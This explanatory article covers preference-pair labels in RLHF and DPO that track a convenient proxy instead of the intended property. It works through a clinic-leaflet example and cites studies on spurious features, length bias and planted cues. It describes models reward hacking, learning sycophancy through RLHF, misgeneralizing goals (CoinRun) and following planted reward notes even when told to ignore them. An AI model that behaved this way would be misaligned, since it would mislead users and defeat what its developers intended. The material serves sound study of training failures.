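# Preference labels that follow a convenient proxy instead of the intended property

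## Preference pairs, labels and the property they stand for

A large language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it answers questions unreliably. Developers then tune it, and much of the tuning uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers want the label to record the intended criterion, which is the property they hope to see more of, such as truthfulness, safety or support from a given document.

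Checking every pair against the intended criterion is slow and often expensive. The label may instead come from, or closely follow, a proxy, which is something easier to compute, such as which of two models wrote the response, how long it is, or whether a user clicked a thumbs-up. Training uses the labels without the reasons behind them, so a model can get steadily better at the proxy while getting no better, or getting worse, at what the developers wanted.

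### How preference pairs train a model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. First, instruction tuning trains a language model to imitate example answers to instructions. Developers then collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, which gives a response a single numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses score well. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when another language model supplies the comparisons.

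Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

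Only the difference in scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13.

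Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. They showed that one can recover any reward from the model $\pi$ that is best for it. Divide the probability that $\pi$ gives a response by the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it, take the logarithm, and multiply by $\beta$, the weight of the drift penalty. The result equals the reward except for a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over pairs:

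$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model $\pi_\theta$ may move from that reference. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders contrary to their labels, so a mislabelled pair that the model had ordered correctly gets an especially large weight. Neither loss contains a term for why a response was labelled "chosen".

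### What "the label" can mean

For example, a clinic might want a chat assistant whose answers are supported by its own patient leaflets. For each patient question, the person building the training set generates two answers with the same model, one with the relevant leaflet in the prompt and one without it. The builder marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, and stores both with the question and the leaflet, but nobody checks either answer against the leaflet.

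This will often give the right label. But suppose a patient asks how long to keep the dressing on a small wound without stitches, and the leaflet gives two days for such wounds and seven for wounds with stitches. With the leaflet in its prompt, the model confuses the two and writes "our leaflet advises seven days". Without the leaflet, it writes "usually about two days", which happens to match the leaflet. The builder's rule marks the wrong, seven-day answer as chosen.

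The word "label" blurs three things here. The first is the intended criterion, whether the leaflet supports the answer, which is a relation between two texts. The second is the procedure that assigned the label, which checked only whether the leaflet was in the prompt when the model wrote the answer. That fact is the proxy. The third is what a model can read in the text during training. The text doesn't record whether the leaflet was in the prompt, but answers generated from a leaflet tend to mention it, reuse its headings and give exact figures. A pattern like this, from which a model can tell the proxy's value, is a trace.

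Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, make a related distinction between features of a response that carry the desired trait and "spurious" features, such as length or an agreeable tone, that merely accompany the chosen label in the training data. A reward model that relies on the spurious features can rank pairs well while the correlation holds, but its accuracy drops on data without it.

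The clinic's labels are rule-assigned, meaning that the builder's method of constructing each pair fixed the label and nobody compared the responses. A judged label comes from a person or a model that did compare them. Rule-assigned labels are common practice. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter "g". To make a pair, one prompts a model once with the letter constraint and once without it, and marks the constrained poem as chosen. The clinic's builder did the same thing with a leaflet in place of the constraint. However, a few lines of code could confirm that the sentences start with "g", whereas confirming that a leaflet supports an answer takes a careful reader.

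A rule can assign good labels. In mathematics, another of Lambert's examples, it can mark a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, which comes much closer to testing the criterion itself. Human judgment can also produce bad labels, since a hurried rater at the clinic might pick the longer answer without opening the leaflet. Lambert also points out that "chosen" often means only "better than the alternative shown". If both answers about the dressing were wrong and a rater chose the less harmful one, the label would still be sound.

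### Problems that look similar

Random label error is the simplest of these. For example, a rater means to click the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one. Such slips don't depend on what the answers contain, so over many pairs they favour no particular kind of answer, whereas the clinic's errors all favour the answer generated with the leaflet.

Raters can also disagree without either making a mistake. For example, when two nurses compare two answers that the leaflet supports equally well, one may prefer the two-sentence answer and the other the answer that lists warning signs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. They argue against the practice in reward modelling of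 treating this disagreement as simple noise. The dressing pair differs because anyone who opened the leaflet would reverse the label.

Reward hacking is harder to distinguish from the proxy problem, partly because writers on it also use the word "proxy". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving. The reward must correlate with the true objective under the base policy, and optimizing the reward must then produce a worse true outcome than that policy did. In one of their cases, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a sound reward. Training to maximize speed broke that correlation, and total commuting time ended up worse than under the base policy. Optimization caused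 the harm there, whereas the label on the clinic's dressing pair is wrong before anyone has optimized anything. The proxy problem can still lead to reward hacking, since training a language model against a reward model that scores leaflet-sounding phrases highly encourages it to produce many of them. Ye and colleagues use "reward hacking" differently, applying it to the reward model's own reliance on spurious features.

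In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but the model still learns the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The agent instead learned to go to the end of the level, which during training had nearly always meant collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the objective designers intend, the objective they train on, and the objective that best describes the resulting behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two. The clinic's problem is a gap between the first two, because its labels record something other than what it wants.

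The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though. Suppose the answer generated with the leaflet had been the better supported one in every training pair. All the labels would then be correct, and a model that still learned to prefer leaflet-sounding phrases would be a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

### When a proxy label does harm

Three conditions must all hold: the proxy and the intended criterion must favor different responses in some pairs, the proxy must correspond to some feature of the text, and that feature must be easier to learn than the criterion.

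If having the leaflet in the prompt always produced the better supported answer, the builder's rule would give the same labels as a careful nurse would, at a fraction of the cost. The conflict set consists of the pairs on which the proxy and the criterion favour different responses, and it includes the dressing pair. It can be empty in the training data and gain pairs later, for instance when patients start asking about things that the leaflets do not cover.

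Now suppose an editor rewrites every answer in one house style, so thoroughly that nothing in the wording shows which answer came from the leaflet. The labels on the conflict set are still wrong, but a model has no pattern to which it could attach the errors, and they act like noise. A short calculation shows why this is less damaging. Let $p$ be the probability that a correct labelling procedure would favour $y_1$, and let each label be reversed with probability $\rho$, whatever the text contains. The recorded label then favours $y_1$ with probability

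$$p' = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\rho)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, $p'$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$, so the better response stays ahead by a smaller margin. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly. If one leaflet is so confusing that most answers based on it are wrong, $\rho$ exceeds one half for questions on that topic, and a model can detect the topic from the prompt.

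Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for DPO in a simplified setting, where the preference is a linear function of the features and the features are distributed symmetrically. Label reversals that are independent of the features shrink the scale of the fitted preference but do not change its direction. If the reversals instead fall exactly where the true preference disagrees with some other direction in the feature space, the recorded labels follow that other direction, and the fitted preference increasingly follows it too. This is a simplified version of the clinic's situation, in which the other direction corresponds to the trace.

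Noise still makes the trained model worse. Luo and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons. When they reversed 10% of the labels at random, the resulting model won 45.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on clean labels. When they reversed 30%, it won 34.5%. Reward models may be less sensitive to noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and stayed competitive with the version trained on clean labels. A version trained on entirely random labels scored 0.532, close to chance.

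The most direct evidence that a trace makes errors worse comes from Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*. They reversed some of the labels in a public set of dialogue preferences, either at random or according to length so that shorter responses tended to win, and then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the set with DPO. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ordered correctly.

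| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| According to length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Reversing a tenth of them by length lowered it by more than eleven and left the model barely better than chance. These are results for one small model, and the lower row does not fall steadily, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but the length-based errors did more damage at every rate. Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, and it held up well against random reversals. With 40% of labels reversed by length, it ordered only 44.9% of pairs correctly, worse than both plain DPO and chance, so a method that assumes random noise can evidently make things worse when the errors have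 a pattern.

Few traces are easier for a reward model to detect than length. The clinic's trace is nearly as easy, since the model can pick up a phrase like "our leaflet advises" from the answer alone. To assess support, it has to find the right line in the leaflet, recognize that the line concerns wounds without stitches, and compare the number of days. A fainter trace, such as a slight difference in comma frequency, might take so many pairs to learn that the model would learn a good deal about support first.

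## Why training learns the proxy

Suppose the clinic's builder makes 1,000 pairs with the leaflet rule. A careful nurse would agree with 900 of the labels, because in those pairs the answer written with the leaflet really is better supported. She would reverse the other 100, including the label on the dressing pair. The trace matches the labels more often than the criterion does. The chosen answer sounds more like a leaflet than the rejected one in 980 pairs, and in the other 20 the answer written without the leaflet happens to have the more leaflet-like wording.

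Now compare two very simple reward models. One always gives the better supported answer a lead of $m$ points, and the other always gives the leaflet-sounding answer a lead of $m$ points. If a model's ranking matches a fraction $a$ of the labels, its average loss is

$$L(m) = -a \log \sigma(m) - (1-a)\log \sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = a$, that is, when the lead $m$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The table gives each model's best possible results, with losses in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

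| The model favours | Labels matched | Best lead | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better supported answer | 900 | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| The leaflet-sounding answer | 980 | 3.89 | 0.098 |

Training favours the proxy because following it gives a lower loss. For the model that follows the intended property, about 70% of the loss comes from the 100 wrongly labelled pairs, each of which adds 2.30 nats.

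A real reward model can use both signals. Assume that the 20 pairs with a misleading trace are split evenly between right and wrong labels. The trace and the criterion then point to different answers in 116 pairs, and the label matches the trace in 98 of them. The best fit gives a lead of 3.89 for the trace and 2.20 for support, with a loss of 0.064. This model has learned something about support, but whenever the two signals conflict, it still ranks the leaflet-sounding answer first, with a predicted probability of about 84%.

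The order of learning matters too. Learning to check support cuts the loss by more than half for a model that starts with equal scores, and so a loss of 0.693, but only from 0.098 to 0.064 for a model that has already learned the trace. Once a model has learned the trace, little pressure remains to learn the harder skill. An obvious trace can take effect very early. In *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the DPO loss fell to near zero within the first few steps when the chosen responses came from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the model being trained.

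### When someone judges the pairs

Judged labels change this comparison. Suppose a nurse relabels the same 1,000 pairs by checking the leaflet, and clicks the wrong button on 20 of them at random. The criterion now matches 980 labels and the trace only about 869, so their lowest possible losses are 0.098 and 0.388. Once a reward model follows support, also using the trace does not lower the loss further, because the remaining errors are random.

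This only holds if the model can identify which answer the leaflet supports. Suppose a small reward model does so correctly in 80% of pairs. Its judgments then match about 788 of the nurse's labels, fewer than the trace matches, and the best fit puts more weight on the trace than on those judgments. So with judged labels, training can favor a correlated feature over the criterion when the criterion is hard to assess. A more capable model would help with the nurse's labels but not with the builder's, because even a model that reads leaflets perfectly fits the builder's labels better by following the trace.

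### Two channels for spurious weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of competition mathematically. It studies DPO on a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Training changes only the weights. Some features are causal, which means they determine how good a response is, and the rest are spurious. In this setting DPO becomes logistic regression on the difference between the chosen response's features and the rejected one's.

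With one causal and one spurious feature, their solution takes a short form. Let $u$ be the chosen answer's support minus the rejected answer's, let $t$ be the same difference for the trace, and write $E$ for the average over all pairs. Training settles at a weight on the trace, relative to the reference model, of

$$w_t = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{E[u^2]\,E[t] - E[ut]\,E[u]}{E[u^2]\,E[t^2] - E[ut]^2}.$$

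The numerator contains both channels that Moya and colleagues identify. In the first, which they call "mean spurious bias", $E[t]$ is nonzero because chosen answers have more of the trace on average. This channel operates from the first training step, when the gradient for each weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature. In the second, "causal-spurious correlation leakage", $E[ut]$ is nonzero because support and the trace tend to occur together, so some of the credit for support can go to the trace. They prove that if either quantity is nonzero, the trace "generically" gets a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data.

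The word "generically" is needed because there are exceptions, and the nurse's labels are one. Let $u$ be $+1$ when the chosen answer is the better supported one and $-1$ otherwise, and let $t$ be coded the same way for the trace. The builder's labels give $E[u] = 0.8$, $E[t] = 0.96$ and $E[ut] = 0.768$, so the numerator is $0.96 - 0.768 \times 0.8 \approx 0.35$, and the trace gets a positive weight. The nurse's labels give $E[u] = 0.96$ and $E[t] \approx 0.737$, with $E[ut]$ unchanged. Both channels are still open, but $E[t]$ and $0.768 \times 0.96$ cancel exactly, so the numerator is 0 and the trace gets no weight.

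They also cancel more generally when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score that depends only on the causal features, and the trained model has access to those features. The best-fitting weights are then the true ones, and the spurious weight is zero. The theorem therefore matters most when the label carries information about the trace beyond what the causal features explain, as the builder's labels do, or when the model measures the causal features badly, as the small reward model above does.

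Even where the terms cancel, the trace may matter early in training. Under the nurse's labels, its weight rises at first because $E[t]$ is positive, and falls back only as training continues, so a short run could end before the weight is gone. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, makes the related argument that DPO steadily raises the weight on a feature that chosen items have more of than rejected ones.

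 That paper's proof relies on the direction of the gradient, though, and under the nurse's labels that direction eventually reverses.

The formula assumes that features divide cleanly into causal and spurious ones, and that changing the spurious ones alone leaves human preferences unchanged. It also assumes that the margins between responses are small enough that the sigmoid is close to a straight line. The clinic example breaks this last assumption. For the builder's labels, the formula gives the trace about 5.5 times the weight of support, whereas the exact fit above gives it about 1.8 times (3.89 against 2.20). The formula gets the sign and order of the weights right in this example, but the sizes it gives are unreliable.

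### Why more data of the same kind does not help

If the builder makes 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the trace will match about 98,000 labels and the criterion about 90,000. The lowest possible loss stays at 0.098 for the trace and 0.325 for the criterion, so the larger dataset only makes training more certain to favor the trace.

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall after deployment into two parts. The estimation term comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the deployment data, and more training data from the same source does not change it. Their bound on the shortfall assumes that feature sizes and weights are limited and that the deployment data do not differ too much from the training data. The weight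 on a spurious feature does little harm while that feature keeps its relation to quality, but becomes harmful once deployment adds many pairs to the conflict set.

Their experiments go beyond the log-linear case. They trained a small neural network on features that they had mixed together, so that the network could not see which were causal. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network ordered only about 25% of pairs correctly, and more training data did not raise that figure. They then used DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and employee count merely correlated with the answer. Accuracy was 92% with the correlation in place, 74% without it and 64% with the correlation reversed. So this model had learned a good deal about hotels and a good deal about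 lobbies. (The paper also proposes a remedy, which adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels.)

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found a similar plateau in robotics. Standard reward-learning methods improved only slightly as the dataset grew from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. The paper attributes the plateau to spurious features that the extra comparisons reinforced.

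### How tuning amplifies a small reward

A reward model's preference for a trace may be slight and still change the tuned language model a lot. RLHF's penalty for drift from the reference model is usually $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Solving the formula behind DPO for the policy gives the best one under that penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

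where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers contain the phrase "our leaflet advises", and the phrase adds 0.5 to an answer's reward without affecting anything else. If two answers are otherwise equal, this means the one with the phrase is preferred only 62% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5 \approx 148$. The odds go from 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, to about 7.8, so the phrase now appears in about 89% of answers, including many for which the model had seen no leaflet. With $\beta = 0.2$ it would appear in about 39% of answers, and with $\beta = 0.05$ in almost all of them.

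Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general version for any unwanted behaviour. Their main case is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt show the behaviour. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those responses and $M_0$ its average over the rest. Optimization then changes the rate of the behaviour by

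$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

For the leaflet phrase this gives an increase of about 84 percentage points, from 5% to 89%, as before. If the reference model never shows the behaviour, $p$ is zero and optimization cannot amplify it. The sign of the change depends on $M_1 - M_0$. When optimization is weak, the sign depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few responses with extreme rewards can dominate the exponential averages, so optimization can make a behaviour more common even if its average reward is lower.

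Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive. This condition can fail even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons. For example, if they favour agreement with 60% probability in nine comparisons out of ten, but with only 1% probability in the tenth, the average log-odds are negative and correction gets the higher average reward.

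To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, though on most of these prompts the reward favoured correction. The theory behind the prediction assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimization, which real training lacks.

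### Experiments with planted cues

To test whether models learn a proxy in this way, researchers can plant a cue in the training data and then remove it, move it or reverse it. Since they control the cue and keep the rest of the data the same, they can attribute a change in behaviour to it. Natural data rarely allow such a clean test, because natural cues are numerous, often faint, and mixed up with quality, whereas a planted cue is usually a fixed string with a known frequency and no bearing on quality. For example, exact figures copied from a leaflet reveal an answer's source, but they may also make the answer better, so deleting them changes two things at once. Researchers can therefore use planted cues to show that a training method can learn a proxy, and how strong the correlation has to be in a given set-up, but not how common such proxies are in real datasets or how much of a deployed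 model's behaviour comes from them.

The broadest of these experiments had mixed results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built nine datasets, each with a planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways: supervised tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked good or bad. Testing every combination produced 162 trained models. The table shows average accuracy in percent for five of the nine datasets, first at the 10% level and then at the 90% level.

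| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: answers come from late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
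| Document questions: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Much of this fits the idea that a proxy does harm only where it conflicts with the criterion. A solution can contain the word "number" and still be correct, so a model that learns to use the word loses no accuracy. A model that learns to reply "no answer" fails every question that has one, and on that dataset supervised tuning and KTO lost a lot of accuracy. DPO lost only 2.5 points there, but it had started from a much lower accuracy than supervised tuning. The models may have learned the cue even where accuracy stayed flat, because the evaluation measured task accuracy and did not test whether a model would pick a wrong response with the cue over a right one without it.

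Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested reward models on that kind of conflict. In a public set of human-labelled dialogues, they added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time they added it to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. A standard reward model ordered 59.2% of the test pairs from the same dataset correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the prefix. Average accuracy on other datasets fell from 59.7% to 53.9%.

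If the prefixes were independent, exactly one response had the prefix in 42% of test pairs. A reward model that followed the prefix in all of those pairs, and judged the rest as well as before, would still have ordered about 62% of all test pairs correctly. The first drop took the actual model's accuracy below that, which suggests that the model had also learned less about the content of the responses. However, Yang and colleagues had first tuned the underlying language model to use the prefix, which may also have reduced accuracy.

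In both experiments, the planted cue predicted the label imperfectly. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) used a cue that predicted the label perfectly and kept every label correct. They trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each correct option carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and each wrong option "(Reward: 0)". A model could reach zero loss by answering the questions or by reading the notes, so the labels did not favor either method.

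When the high score was moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without notes. When tested without notes, the models trained with them still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed their dependence on the notes. The effect was just as strong when a nonsense word, "Florp", replaced "reward", so the word's meaning was not the cause. In a single test of an instruction to ignore the note, two models still followed the note on 97% and 100% of questions.

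Jia and Wu then used school mathematics problems to vary how often the cue marked the correct option. Cue-following rose steeply and was halfway through its rise when the cue was right about 86–94% of the time, depending on the model. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar threshold in reinforcement learning, where a planted cue led models to use a search tool on mathematics questions. The habit was clear when at least 80% of training examples matched the cue and mostly absent at 70%.

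The loss calculation suggests why there might be a threshold. If a model's own answers and the cue make independent errors, the best fit follows whichever is right more often. In Jia and Wu's mathematics test, models trained with a cue that was right only half the time answered 81–87% of problems correctly without the cue. That is close to the range of cue accuracy at which models switched to following the cue. The match is rough, and this explanation is untested. Jia and Wu suggest that the cue may win because it is a simpler rule to learn, but they did not measure simplicity.

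They also repeated the experiment with DPO on one model, Qwen3-8B, using the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. When the cue was on a wrong option, the model gave that option's letter the highest score on 80.9% of questions at $\beta = 0.05$ and on 61.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A supervised version scored 99.0%, but it used a different learning rate, so the two methods are only roughly comparable. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model gave the letter A the highest score on every question, which made the measurement useless. The lower figure at $\beta = 0.1$ would be expected if a stronger tie to the reference model limits how much the model learns to follow the cue, but two usable settings on one model are weak evidence for that. The responses were also single letters, and the cue was in the prompt, whereas the clinic's trace is in the wording of the answers.

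## Labels set by the context a response was written from

The clinic's builder accidentally introduced the kind of cue that the researchers in these experiments added on purpose. Many published methods make preference pairs the same way the builder did. They generate the preferred response with a helpful context, which may be a document, an instruction or an easier form of the same text, and the rejected response without that context or with a harmful one.

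The quality of these labels depends on how much the context helps. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with a document and 60% without it, and its errors in the two conditions are independent. The pairs then divide as follows.

| Which answer is correct | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 36% |
| Only the rejected one | 6% |
| Both | 54% |
| Neither | 4% |

When the two answers differ in correctness, the label is right six times out of seven. But in 58% of pairs both answers are right or both are wrong, and the rule still labels the one written with the document as better. A model can learn nothing from those pairs except how the two kinds of answer differ in other ways, such as tone or level of detail. In practice the same model writes both answers, so it tends to get the same questions wrong both times, which means fewer reversed labels but more ties.

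### Opposite instructions

A developer can reduce the number of ties by making the second context actively bad. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) does this with instructions. It makes two copies of a conversation and adds a few words just before the assistant's reply, asking for a harmless response in one copy and a harmful response in the other. An untuned model completes both, and the reply to the "harmless" copy becomes the chosen response. The usual RLHF steps follow. In the example above, if a bad instruction lowered the share of acceptable answers from 60% to 20%, correctly labelled pairs would double to 72%, reversed pairs would fall to 2% and ties would fall to 26%.

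To limit traces, the method also calls for the two instructions to look as similar as possible, so that the responses differ in harmlessness and little else. Yang and colleagues suggest that this often matters more than maximising the contrast. Matched instructions cannot remove every trace, though. In one of their pairs, a user wants to call someone an insulting name. The chosen reply begins "That's a bad idea" and the rejected one "By all means". These openings fit the intended criterion, but a reward model that relied on them would also favour a reply that opens with a warning and then helps anyway.

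The usual alternative was to generate both responses from the same prompt and have a language model judge which is better. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, human raters preferred the RLCD-trained model for harmlessness, by 5.62 to 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 8. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 4.71 against 4.29.

That comparison changes both the responses and the labels. Yang and colleagues therefore also kept the RLCD responses and had the language model relabel them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original, rule-assigned labels.

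| Task and quality compared | 7B model makes the data | 30B model makes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness prompts: harmlessness | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Harmlessness prompts: helpfulness | 75.8 | 53.2 |
| Helpfulness prompts: helpfulness | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines: quality | 88.8 | 36.4 |

The smaller model was much better at writing contrasting responses than at judging them. At 30 billion parameters this advantage had mostly disappeared, and for story outlines the judged labels gave better results. Both models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the case for labelling by instruction alone is probably weaker now.

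The reward models were less impressive than the models they helped to tune. On human-labelled harmlessness pairs, those trained on RLCD data agreed with the label only 52.4% of the time (7B) and 55.9% (30B). Those trained on a model's judgments did worse, at 35.6% and 45.7%. A reward model trained on strong contrasts may learn to separate a refusal from eager assistance without learning much about finer differences.

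### With and without the document

Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, came closest to what the clinic's builder did. They used models with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and 5,780 questions about Wikipedia articles. To make the chosen answer, they gave the model the relevant passage and always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). For the rejected answer, they removed the passage, sampled ten answers at random and kept the one that most strongly contradicted the chosen answer, according to a separate model that detects contradictions.

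They explicitly assume that an answer written with the document will be more truthful than one written without it. They tested this assumption on the resulting models by having GPT-4, given the source document, compare each DPO-trained model with its instruction-tuned starting point on 200 questions about other articles. For comparison, they built pairs without documents, choosing the answer most consistent with the model's other answers and rejecting the least consistent one.

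| Model | Pairs made with documents: wins / losses (%) | Pairs made without documents: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 54.0 / 16.0 | 35.2 / 22.8 |
| 7B | 40.4 / 9.9 | 25.4 / 22.8 |
| 13B | 36.9 / 12.0 | 27.5 / 28.5 |

The assumption therefore held well enough on average for training to help. However, these figures do not measure how many labels were right, and the document may not account for the whole gain. The chosen and rejected answers also differed in how the model generated them (most probable token versus random sampling), whereas the pairs made without documents used random sampling for both. Because the test articles were new, the gain cannot come mainly from facts memorized from the training articles. It may reflect better recall of older knowledge or a more careful way of answering.

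Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen answer is not always better, and they filter the data. One filter drops a question if the model's answers with the document contradict one another. The other drops a question if the model's answers without the document mostly agree with the chosen answer, since the model apparently already knows it. Filtering left 2,379 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the unfiltered set lowered that model's average on five general benchmarks from 53.1 to 50.9, while training on the filtered set raised it to 53.3.

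The second filter removes many of the ties, which is useful because a model can learn only manner from a tie. But a contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. In the 90% and 60% example, dropping every pair in which both answers are correct would raise the share of reversed labels from 6% to 13%. The clinic's dressing pair could pass both filters if the model misreads the leaflet consistently, because it would then answer "seven days" every time it has the leaflet, which contradicts "two days". When the chosen answer is wrong, looking for the answer that contradicts it most strongly may even lead to rejecting a correct one.

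The prompt also told the model not to mention the document. At the clinic, this would remove the most obvious trace, "our leaflet advises", but leave the exact figures and borrowed headings.

### The same text as an image

The two contexts can also contain the same information in different forms. Models that accept images can process a long text using fewer tokens when its pages are supplied as pictures. In Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, this cut the average input from 20,673 tokens to 8,145 but also made the model less accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 on VTCBench, a test of long-document understanding, when it received text, and 35.1 when it received images of the same text.

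To close the gap, Liang and colleagues generated one answer from the text and one from the images, and marked the text-based answer as chosen. During DPO, the prompt for both answers contained the images. The score with images rose to 53.8.

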